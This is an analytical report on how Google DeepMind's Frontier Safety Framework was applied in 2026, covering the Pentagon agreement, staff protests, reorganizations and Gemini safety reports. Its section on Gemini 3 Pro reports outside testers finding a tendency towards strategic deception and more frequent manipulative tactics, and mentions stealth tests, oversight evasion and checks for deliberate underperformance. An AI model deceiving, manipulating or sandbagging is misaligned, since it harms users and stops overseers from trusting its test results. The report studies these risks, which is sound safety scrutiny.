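*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon also ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. By the time Google signed, its managers could see that refusing might lose the company much more than one contract.

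More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported on 27 April that the signatories included staff from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. They argued that rejecting all classified work was the only way Google could be sure of avoiding a part in "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

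Accounts differ on whether the letter came before or after the agreement. Nolan says it came after and had more than 580 signatures. But Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) still described the deal as a proposal on 28 April, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, recalls signing the letter before he learned of the agreement. The letter was therefore almost certainly an attempt to prevent the deal.

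Staff and reporters also described the terms differently. Semafor, citing The Information, wrote that Google's proposal had included conditions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In a post that Fortune quoted, Turner wrote that Google had affirmed it could not veto the government's uses and had committed to changing its safety filters at the government's request. These accounts are compatible if the contract sets out what the government should not do but gives Google no way to enforce it, which is how Turner reads it.

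The clause on filters is the most relevant to the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework's misuse rules do not ordinarily cover what a military customer does with Gemini. But Google's safety cases depend partly on safeguards that block dangerous answers, and a case written for the public version of a model might not hold for a version with different filters. It is unclear which filters the clause covers. Under the framework, removing a filter that blocks discussion of military planning would matter much less than removing one that blocks instructions for making a pathogen.

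The main argument for such agreements is that democracies need capable AI to compete with authoritarian states, and that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use lawful technology. Turner objected that legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could analyse personal data on a huge scale, so "lawful" may permit more than they intended. He added that Google's revised AI Principles call for judging whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, which the company cannot do without knowing what the project is. Turner also thought Google could have supplied AI for many military uses while excluding a few by contract. That seems right in principle, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests it might not have accepted such terms.

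The dispute strengthened a union campaign at the London office. Fortune (2026) reported that in early May, staff asked Google to recognize two unions, the CWU and Unite, to represent around 1,000 people. They said they would begin a legal process to compel recognition if Google did not agree or accept mediated talks within 10 working days. They also wanted Google to restore its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had dropped in February 2025. According to Nolan, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. By August the two sides were still arguing about which staff the unions would represent.

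### A safety researcher's attempt to stop the deal

Turner left on 9 June 2026 because of the Pentagon agreement, after more than two years on the laboratory's AI safety team. His *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is the most detailed public account of how a member of that team tried to change company policy.

Turner drew up a 25-page proposal containing contract language and oversight mechanisms. The contract terms would have allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out weapons that choose targets without human control. A new review body would have advised managers on contracts. Managers could have overruled it, but Google's AI staff would have learned of this from an annual report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior employees gave it an initial review, but the senior staff never answered Turner. A few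 weeks later Google signed the deal. Turner learned of it at 11:45 pm in a Signal group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

Turner also appealed to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean agreed to co-sign a court brief supporting Anthropic and met Turner for lunch. Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to resign if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. He guesses that Dean never did, because he would have expected such a threat to result in at least some binding limits in the contract. This reasoning is weak, since the threat could have failed and Turner had no access to senior executives' conversations.

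Turner's account of what happened to the proposal is better evidence, because he took part in those exchanges and describes them specifically. A safety researcher could give the laboratory's chief executive a detailed plan, but nobody had to evaluate it before Google signed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in Britain, gave a similar account. According to IBTimes UK, she told Bloomberg that the company had responded to staff concerns by encouraging employees to trust its leaders, and added that "it's all left very broad".

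Turner's evidence supports the claim that safety-minded staff had little influence over this contract, but not his broader conclusion that they had hardly any influence. He was campaigning on a matter outside his research, and the decision concerned a customer rather than the safety of a new model. An employee's view of the Pentagon is not a formal reason to object to a contract in the way that a poor test result is a formal reason for a safety team to object to a release. Turner's article does not discuss the Frontier Safety Framework. He has also acknowledged a counterexample, in which Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review.

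Turner's strongest criticism was of Hassabis's approach to governance. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he tried to secure safety guarantees that would not depend on trust. He later told his biographer that he had focused on building trust instead, so that he would have a seat "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner replied that Hassabis had that seat throughout the negotiations, yet staff with ethical concerns won no binding concession. He acknowledged that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But safeguards that rely on one executive's influence last only as long as that influence does, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory eight weeks after Turner left.

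### The change of command in August

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day to start a company with several colleagues. Turner, who had criticized Dean for staying, welcomed his decision to leave but noted that no public information connects it to the Pentagon agreement.

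In the memos that Google published, Pichai wrote that the company had to accelerate its work and that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a safety or responsibility team. Hassabis wrote that it was critical to "get the next steps right" so that artificial general intelligence goes well for humanity, but he presented this as the purpose of his own new role.

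This omission does not show that the safety teams had lost their place. Dragan still headed AI safety and alignment at the laboratory two months later, and "frontier AI research" could easily include her organization. Pichai had also not mentioned safety staff when he moved the Gemini app team in October 2024. A more important omission concerns Hassabis, who had helped lead the development of version 2.0 of the framework. He said he would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, but neither memo indicates whether he would still help approve models or revisions to the framework.

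Kavukcuoglu may also have taken charge well before the formal handover. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". 赵 quotes Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Mallaby thought Kavukcuoglu had in practice been running the laboratory's research for quite some time, and that the announcement only made this official. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

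This makes it harder to use 5 August as a dividing line, because a gradual transfer of authority could have begun before version 3.1 came out in April. None of these people gave a date for the transfer or connected it to the framework.

Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, because Hassabis had given up the title of chief executive and nobody had replaced him. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said many colleagues were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. The engineers also thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) likewise reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership there.

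A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting. The spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain in London, and that the laboratory would keep "separate leadership and research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu.

The company's answer on location is only partly convincing, because most of the leaders can stay in London while the person in charge works in California. Both sides could be right about independence, since researchers may keep the freedom to choose their projects while the laboratory as a whole becomes more like an ordinary Google division. The loss of the chief executive's title supports the engineers' account, but titles are weak evidence of how people make decisions. Nolan's sources asked for anonymity, and she identifies them only as engineers, so readers cannot tell whether any of them worked on safety or had seen a release decision.

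Commercial pressure is enough to explain the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and Google had recently lost several well-known researchers to competitors. Axios noted that the announcement followed widespread employee pushback. There is no evidence that Google replaced Hassabis because of a dispute over safety testing. The new arrangement could still affect testing, because the person responsible for the laboratory's safety work had also taken over a flagship model that was months late.

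### The AI responsibility team moves to Global Affairs

Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move its AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, the reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the change. The Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board. Google moved the team in early September, as part of a wider reorganization that brought Google DeepMind closer to the rest of the company.

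The team had about 90 members, more than the highest estimate of the AGI Safety and Alignment team's size in 2024. Besides its CBRN testing, the team studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on users.

Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same article, so their reports do not independently confirm it. The basic facts are still secure, because an internal announcement is about the best possible evidence of a transfer, and Google defended the move without denying it.

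#### What the staff feared

Members of the team worried that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make it harder to detect threats, which DIGITIMES reported included cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which could keep them from asking the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, but the company refused.

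The worry about access is the easier one to assess. Evaluators need a version of the model without its added safeguards and need to know when further training has changed its abilities. Evaluators in another division can get both if the developers cooperate, as outside testers do. But they are less likely to hear early about an unplanned change or an odd result. The team might therefore keep its formal test programme intact but lose the informal knowledge that helps it decide what to test next.

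Google argued for closeness to the laboratory when it moved responsible AI staff there in 2024. The 90 people it moved out in 2026 may not have been the same staff, and different work can call for different arrangements. But if closeness was valuable in 2024, Google needed to explain why it mattered less for people who test models for weapons risks.

The fear of losing independence is more complicated, because the move could free the testers from one pressure but would introduce another. Inside the laboratory, they shared a chief with the people trying to release Gemini, whereas Global Affairs has no models of its own to ship. But the division's job includes persuading governments that Google's products are safe and that new regulation should suit the company. A study showing that a chatbot harmed its users would be awkward for a lobbyist even if it did not delay any launch. Staff had raised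 a similar objection in 2022, when Google put its Responsible Innovation team in the same division and some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than consumers, according to WIRED reporting reproduced in celebsover50's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

The work on chatbots and their users is probably more exposed to this pressure than CBRN testing is. Few people would gain from hiding a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and new laws give Google's policy staff a reason to want accurate results. Research on psychological harm involves more judgement about what to study and publish, and its findings could support lawsuits or regulation.

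The refused transfers are harder to interpret because it is unclear how many members asked or what reasons managers gave. The requests suggest that some members took the problem seriously enough to try to leave the team. Even a manager who wanted the team to succeed would have had reason to refuse, since it could have lost some of its most experienced testers to other groups. But the refusals meant that researchers who had joined an AI laboratory had to work for a policy division or find another job.

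#### Google's reply

Google answered that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility. It said that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This benefit is plausible, because people who study similar harms for different products can share methods, and a single product manager may find a larger group harder to ignore.

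Google's reply did not address the staff's main objections. A team can be closer to other responsibility staff and still be further from the model's developers. Google did not say whether the testers would keep their access to unfinished models, who could overrule their findings, or why it had refused the transfers. A written guarantee on any of these points would have been more reassuring than a general statement about safety.

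#### The new chain of command

Before the transfer, the team's work came under the head of the laboratory, who had been Kavukcuoglu since 5 August. Afterwards it came under the executives who run Google's public policy. A disagreement between the CBRN testers and Gemini's developers would therefore be between two divisions, and Pichai might have to settle it if their managers could not. This could help the testers get a serious warning to the top of the company. It could also discourage them from raising a doubtful result, because doing so would turn a technical disagreement into a dispute between departments.

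Google DeepMind had already put some safety and policy work under one manager. Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes Lue as its vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs, in charge of the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. In February 2025, Lue had been general counsel and head of governance. The profile was online by May 2026, so Lue had the new title before the transfer.

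If the AI responsibility team was part of Lue's group, its members already shared a senior manager with the laboratory's lawyers and policy staff. The move would then have been less abrupt than it looked, and the main change would have been whom that manager reported to. But the profile does not specify which safety teams Lue oversaw, and neither Drecksler nor Blueprint for Free Speech named the executive who would run the transferred team. It is also not known whether Lue moved with the team.

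### The team's duties under the framework

Version 3.1 does not name the AI responsibility team or any other internal body, so Google could move 90 people to another division without revising the framework. Readers could not have learned of the move from the published text.

The team's reported tasks still make it possible to identify the duties it probably performed.

| Work under version 3.1 | Likely part of the transferred team | Strength of the evidence |
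|---|---|---|
| Testing models against the CBRN alert threshold, TCL and CCL | Ran internal tests | Strong for CBRN testing in general; the link to these thresholds is an inference |
| Comparing what an attacker could do with and without the model | Supplied test results and specialist judgement | Plausible, because the CBRN thresholds require this comparison |
| Testing for harmful manipulation | Contributed research on how chatbots affect people | Uncertain; its studies covered effects on users, while the CCL covers deliberate misuse |
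| Writing safety cases for CBRN risks | Provided evidence | Uncertain |
| Deciding whether to accept a risk and release a model | None known | No account gives the team this power |

Moving CBRN testing is important because this testing had already led the laboratory to prepare extra safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The new CBRN TCL also depends on a vague line between significant and severe harm. Two honest testers could reach different answers, so their loyalties and habits matter more than they would if the test had a simple pass mark.

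The transfer moved only part of the framework to Global Affairs. The AGI Safety and Alignment team, which tests whether models can evade oversight, was among the groups that stayed in the laboratory. Testing for CBRN risks and testing for loss of human control therefore appear to be in different divisions, although Google judges both under the same framework. The results could become less consistent if the two groups start to require different levels of certainty before reporting a problem.

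Outsiders cannot tell whether the transfer weakened the testing, because that depends on access and authority they cannot observe. The staff objected before or around the time of the move, so their objections are predictions. These deserve weight because the staff knew how the work was done, but they do not establish that any test later became worse. The framework's requirements stayed the same, so if Google now met them less thoroughly, it would be failing to apply version 3.1.

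### The clause against criticism

The public might not hear about such a failure from the people who saw it. In early November, the Washington Post reported that many employees at the London laboratory had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, as a condition of employment. The promise still applies after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that the issue came up after two researchers resigned in October over Google's military work and British colleagues checked their own contracts.

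*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that if the company could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the agreement against former employees. The A.V. Club noted that Google began removing the clause from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. An employee deciding whether to speak would therefore have to trust a statement to a newspaper over the text of a signed contract.

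The clause helps explain why so many of the critics are anonymous, which makes their jobs and motives hard to check. It may also mean that the people who do speak are unusually angry or secure, so their views may not be typical. Because the clause discourages criticism even from former staff, the lack of public complaints about a revision to the framework is poor evidence that the people who worked on it were satisfied.

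In the leaks and testimony of 2026, employees objected to military contracts, the loss of the laboratory's separate identity, a transfer and the terms of their employment. None of the people Nolan and Wilkins quote discusses how Google came to add, remove or loosen a rule in the framework. Someone who helped draft version 3.0 or 3.1 could provide that evidence, but might have signed the same clause.

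## Gemini safety reports: how the framework was applied

Google could move its CBRN testers to another division without changing the framework, so any effect of the transfer would have to appear in how the company tests its models. The best public evidence of that testing is the safety documentation for successive Gemini models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, before the transfer, and Gemini 4 Argon, the first major model after it, in October 2026.

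| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework version | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Days from release to report | Under 30 to a first model card; about 90 to a longer report | 0 | 0 from general release; 13 from the announcement and early access |
| Domains tested | CBRN, cyber, ML R&D, deceptive alignment | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, ML R&D; misalignment as an exploratory area | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, loss of control (including ML R&D) |
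| Thresholds | Cyber alert threshold reached; no CCL | Cyber alert threshold reached; no CCL | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research |
| Outside testers | Unnamed | Unnamed in the report; Google named three a month later | Independent testers in all three misuse domains |
| Stated approver | Unclear; for the related Deep Think model, the Responsibility and Safety Council | None named | Version 3.1 leaves it to "the appropriate governance function" |

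### The late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, free of charge and without publishing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Google then told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report would follow.

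Critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Companies at the summit had agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had helped test the models.

Google published a first model card within a month. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that it lacked important results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. Bankston suggested that Google either had not finished its testing or had a new policy of withholding results until a model was available to all its users. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, which supports the second explanation but does not rule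 out the first.

The company first mentioned outside testers on 28 April, 34 days after release, but did not name them. It later said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, only after the public could use it. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had apparently published a longer report in late June, and that British lawmakers had accused the company of a breach of trust. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.

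The lawmakers had the better argument, because calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk of misuse if anyone can use the model. The "general availability" clause in version 2.0 of the framework made a similar distinction. The clause did not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model reached no CCL. But the model did reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so its abilities were close enough to a dangerous level that prompt disclosure would have been useful.

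The lapse came five months after the Gemini app team joined the laboratory, but competition alone would be enough to explain it. Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the moving thresholds

Google published safety results for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in the newsletter thezvi, called this an improvement on Gemini 2.5 but was disappointed that Google still did not name its outside testers. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3, but did not say which risks each had tested for.

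Google DeepMind tested cyber ability with 12 hard challenges, each requiring a skill an attacker would need, such as exploiting a known weakness in a program. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them by an unintended shortcut, which put it above the alert threshold. Google and an outside company had also built 13 harder challenges that simulate a complete attack, and the model could not finish any of them. Google concluded from these preliminary results that the model was still below the CCL, and it kept its safeguards in place.

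Preparing a harder test in advance made sense, but the conclusion is less certain than it seems. The CCL concerns how much a model helps a human attacker, who can take over when the model gets stuck. A model that cannot complete an attack alone might still do most of the expensive work.

After further analysis, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the CCL for CBRN risks, a question it had left open when it released the model. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of biology laboratory skills. Google attributed the different result to version 3.0 of the framework, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". This is the clearest case of a change in the framework's text affecting how Google classified a model.

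Other evidence also supported the lower classification. Google's experts tried to get the model's help with each stage of an attack, compared that help with what they could find on the internet, and found that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it might also save time for technically trained users but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. Google also considered early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet for physical laboratory work. The change in definition had little practical effect this time because Google kept its CBRN safeguards.

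To test the new manipulation domain, Google recruited 610 people and measured their opinions before and after they either talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read flashcards with common arguments. It also checked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even without instructions to persuade.

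Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at evading oversight. It had solved one of four challenges that tested stealth and three of 11 that tested its understanding of its own situation. Google's reasoning would not apply to a model with the same tendency that was better at evading oversight.

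Google wrote that it "deemed" the model acceptable for deployment, but did not identify who made the decision. Its CBRN and misalignment tests, and all of the outside tests, used a similar earlier version of the model. Google relied on general capability checks and limited extra CBRN testing to show that the final version was not materially different.

### Gemini 4 Argon's two release dates

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and promised a wider release soon. The same day, Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that people who protect computer systems would get it first. Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October. The safety post by Dragan and Popa and the model card are also dated 13 October.

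Google documented Argon on time under the lawmakers' definition of deployment. Selected outsiders could have used it up to 13 days earlier, but the gap was much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and affected far fewer people. Early access for defenders might also fall under version 3.1's exemption for low-risk releases to trusted testers, although there is no sign that Google relied on the exemption.

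Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon is more than 90 pages long, far longer than the one on Gemini 3 Pro. It covers how well Google's safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse withstand attempts to get around them. The CBRN chapter also considers whether the model recognized that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Another new part assesses loss of control as a whole and states the assumptions behind its conclusion. This lets readers dispute particular assumptions, which is harder when a company publishes only test scores.

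### Has AI sped up Google's research?

Argon also tested Google's CCL for accelerating AI research. A model reaches this level only once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours, but left out two that required internet access. The model made 16 attempts at each remaining task, with a two-hour limit per attempt. For most tasks, Google counted the best result and compared it with a solution written by a person. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the older models' scores on two tasks, but its overall score was well below the alert threshold. Google did not report a measurement of the pace of its own progress. It reasoned that a model that does poorly on such a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up research as a whole.

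This is a reasonable way to rule out full automation, but a weaker way to rule out acceleration, because a model that cannot finish a research task might still save hundreds of researchers an hour a day. Once models do well on RE-Bench, their scores are also no longer much help in estimating the pace of real research, which includes many tasks the benchmark does not cover.

Google added a broader assessment for Argon. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people were still involved even though AI was automating some of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by Decrypt in October 2026, gave more detail. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above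 that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

Six weeks later, Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to a November 2026 article in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

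Both statements can be true under the framework's definition, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capability index rose by 10 points this year, as it had in each of the past several years. If researchers without AI would have managed only six points this year, because the easier improvements had run out, AI was responsible for the other four. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, but progress would not have accelerated and no model would have reached the CCL. More frequent releases would not prove acceleration either, since each new model might be a smaller improvement.

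The statements are harder to reconcile on Argon itself. If Kavukcuoglu meant to include Argon's above-trend score, he was crediting AI with part of a jump that Google had attributed to computing power and investment. All three could have contributed. But the more AI contributed, the stronger the case that using it had sped up progress beyond the historical trend, which is what the CCL describes. The main question would then be whether the increase was "substantial", and version 3.1 has no figure for that.

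The 88% figure leaves the question open, because what Google reported is consistent with very different speedups. If code changes all took equal effort and nothing else limited research, doing 12% of them without people would speed up the work by about 14%. If AI also halved the human time needed for the remaining 88%, the work would go about 2.3 times as fast. The figure is more informative about the other ML R&D threshold, full automation, which Argon was evidently some way from reaching.

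The framework does not specify which years count as the "historical" baseline. If Google compares Argon with a period when AI was already helping its researchers, the acceleration will look smaller because the baseline includes part of AI's effect.

Both statements also suited the occasion. A finding of acceleration in the safety report would have brought extra requirements, while an interview gives the head of a laboratory a chance to present it as a leader in the field. I give the report more weight because Google based it on specific measurements and published the reasoning. However, the interview came out later, and Google's use of AI may have changed in between. Since the framework relies on Google's own information about its research, Kavukcuoglu's remark is a good reason for the company to repeat the assessment and publish the index for the months since October.

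### Before and after September 2026

The Argon report is more detailed than its predecessor and shows no sign that transferring the AI responsibility team weakened testing. The CBRN chapter still includes independent outside testing and assessments against the CCL and the new TCL. The other main changes have simpler explanations than the reorganization. Google had introduced TCLs and merged misalignment with ML R&D in version 3.1, about five months before the transfer. A more capable model also required harder tests, as Gemini 3 Pro had already required in cybersecurity.

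But Argon is a poor test of the transfer's effects. Google moved the team in early September and announced the model by the end of the month. Because the laboratory tests its models throughout development, the team may have done much of its work on Argon while still at Google DeepMind. Any loss of informal contact between the testers and Gemini's developers might therefore have come too late to affect Argon.

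The comparison also draws on very little earlier evidence. In July 2026, Google DeepMind listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report on its safety page. It disclosed in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, but model cards only summarize the results. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, Google adopted a new version of the framework, changed the head of the laboratory and moved the team, so comparing one pair of reports cannot separate the effects of these changes.

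Google has continued to publish model cards since the transfer. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for its audio models on 24 September and another for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. These models are smaller or more specialized, so they are less likely to reveal a problem with tests for severe risks.

Reports on the next few major models would be more useful, especially if readers compare each domain separately across them. The transfer would be a likely cause if CBRN testing became less thorough or happened later over several models while the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which stayed in the laboratory, kept testing as thoroughly and as early as before. A decline in both would suggest a company-wide cause, such as pressure to release models faster.

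## The dates compared, and other explanations for each revision

Reports on future models may show whether the 2026 transfer weakened Google's testing, but they cannot explain revisions that Google had already published. To start explaining those, the table below compares the dates of the four versions with the dates of the main organizational changes from April 2024 onwards.

| Date | Revision or shift | Interval |
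|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2024 | Responsible AI teams join Google DeepMind | |
| 17 May 2024 | **Version 1.0** | 29 days after the April reorganization |
| 17 October 2024 | Gemini app team moves to Google DeepMind | 153 days after version 1.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | **Version 2.0** | 110 days after the app transfer; 263 after version 1.0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Kavukcuoglu becomes chief AI architect | 127 days after version 2.0 |
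| 22 September 2025 | **Version 3.0** | 103 days after the promotion; 230 after version 2.0 |
| 17 April 2026 | **Version 3.1** | 310 days after the promotion; 207 after version 3.0 |
| 5 August 2026 | Hassabis steps aside | 110 days after version 3.1 |
| Early September 2026 | AI responsibility team moves to Global Affairs | About 140 days after version 3.1 |

Versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 each came out within four months after a reorganization. But Google reorganizes so often that almost anything it publishes will come soon after a reorganization, so these dates alone don't show that it reorganizes first and then rewrites its safety rules. It helps to work out how often random dates would fit that pattern equally well.

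### How often chance would produce the pattern

If Google had picked the dates of its three later revisions at random from the 700 days between versions 1.0 and 3.1, each would have had about a 47% chance of falling within 120 days after the April 2024 reorganization, the app transfer or Kavukcuoglu's promotion. These three windows cover 331 of the 700 days. The first had already run for 29 days when version 1.0 came out, which leaves 91 days, and the other two add 120 days each.

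Versions 2.0 and 3.0 match, and version 3.1 does not. If each random date has a probability *p* of matching, the chance of at least two matches in three is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* at 0.473, this is 0.46, so random dates would produce at least as many matches as the real ones almost half the time. Even three matches out of three would happen by chance 11% of the time, so a test with only three revisions could not have produced strong evidence.

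The result depends on which shifts count and how long the window is:

| Shifts counted | Window | Share of period covered | Revisions that match | Chance of doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three above | 120 days | 47% | 2 of 3 | 46% |
| The three above | 110 days | 43% | 2 of 3 | 40% |
| The three above | 90 days | 34% | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| The three above | 180 days | 73% | 2 of 3 | 82% |
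| Those three, plus the transfer of the developer tools (January 2025) and Woodward's appointment (April 2025) | 120 days | 64% | 2 of 3 | 70% |
| April 2024 only | 120 days | 13% | 0 of 3 | 100% |

The shortest window that includes both matches is 110 days. Choosing it with hindsight makes the pattern look as meaningful as possible, but random dates would still produce at least as many matches 40% of the time. The last row is probably the most relevant. Of the three main shifts, only the April 2024 reorganization moved responsibility staff, and no later revision came within 120 days of it. Both matches depend on a transfer of product staff and the promotion of one manager.

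The calculation assumes that a revision was equally likely on any day and that the date of one revision did not affect the date of the next. The second assumption is clearly false, because both the revisions and the shifts came at fairly even intervals. The app transfer and the promotion were 237 days apart, and versions 2.0 and 3.0 were 230 days apart. Version 3.0 therefore came almost as long after the promotion as version 2.0 came after the app transfer, so the two matches are closer to one coincidence than to two.

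Two other choices make the pattern look less like chance. The first is to leave out version 3.1, whose date isn't really free to vary because it marks the end of the period. Both remaining versions match, which would happen 22% of the time with random dates, but this choice also discards the only miss. The second is to count version 1.0 by starting the period on 27 October 2023, when Google DeepMind told the British government it was exploring a framework. Three of the four versions then match, and the chance falls to 18%. But a fair test from that date should also include the break-up of the Responsible Innovation team, the creation of Dragan's safety organization and the two shifts of early 2025. Including them raises the chance to at least 50%.

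These figures are all well above 5%, the level below which researchers usually start to take a pattern seriously. A reorganization could still have influenced a revision whose date looks random, but the dates alone give no reason to think one did.

### The Seoul and Paris summits

Version 1.0 came out four days before an AI safety summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies, including Google, signed new commitments there. The full text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. It also committed companies to being open about later changes to their approach, "including their reasons, through public updates". Google has therefore been voluntarily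 committed to explaining its revisions since May 2024.

The summit probably affected when Google released version 1.0, because publishing it that week let the company sign a promise it had already largely kept. Google has not confirmed this. The influence of competitors is better documented. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR's work and a British government paper, and said its own framework tried to put the same principles into practice. The GovAI reviewer notes that Google DeepMind was the third of the leading AI companies to adopt such a framework.

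The April reorganization is a much weaker explanation. The drafters had to consult many people across Google, and they are unlikely to have started and finished the work in 29 days.

The evidence that a summit deadline set the release date is stronger for version 2.0. Google released it the week before the Paris summit, as Semafor pointed out, and Meta published its first framework the same week. In its announcement, Google DeepMind called the Seoul commitments an important step and hoped the new version would contribute further. A random date in the 700-day period would fall in that week 1% of the time, and at least one of three random dates would do so about 3% of the time. This window was also chosen in hindsight, but the Seoul commitments had named the summit as a deadline nine months earlier.

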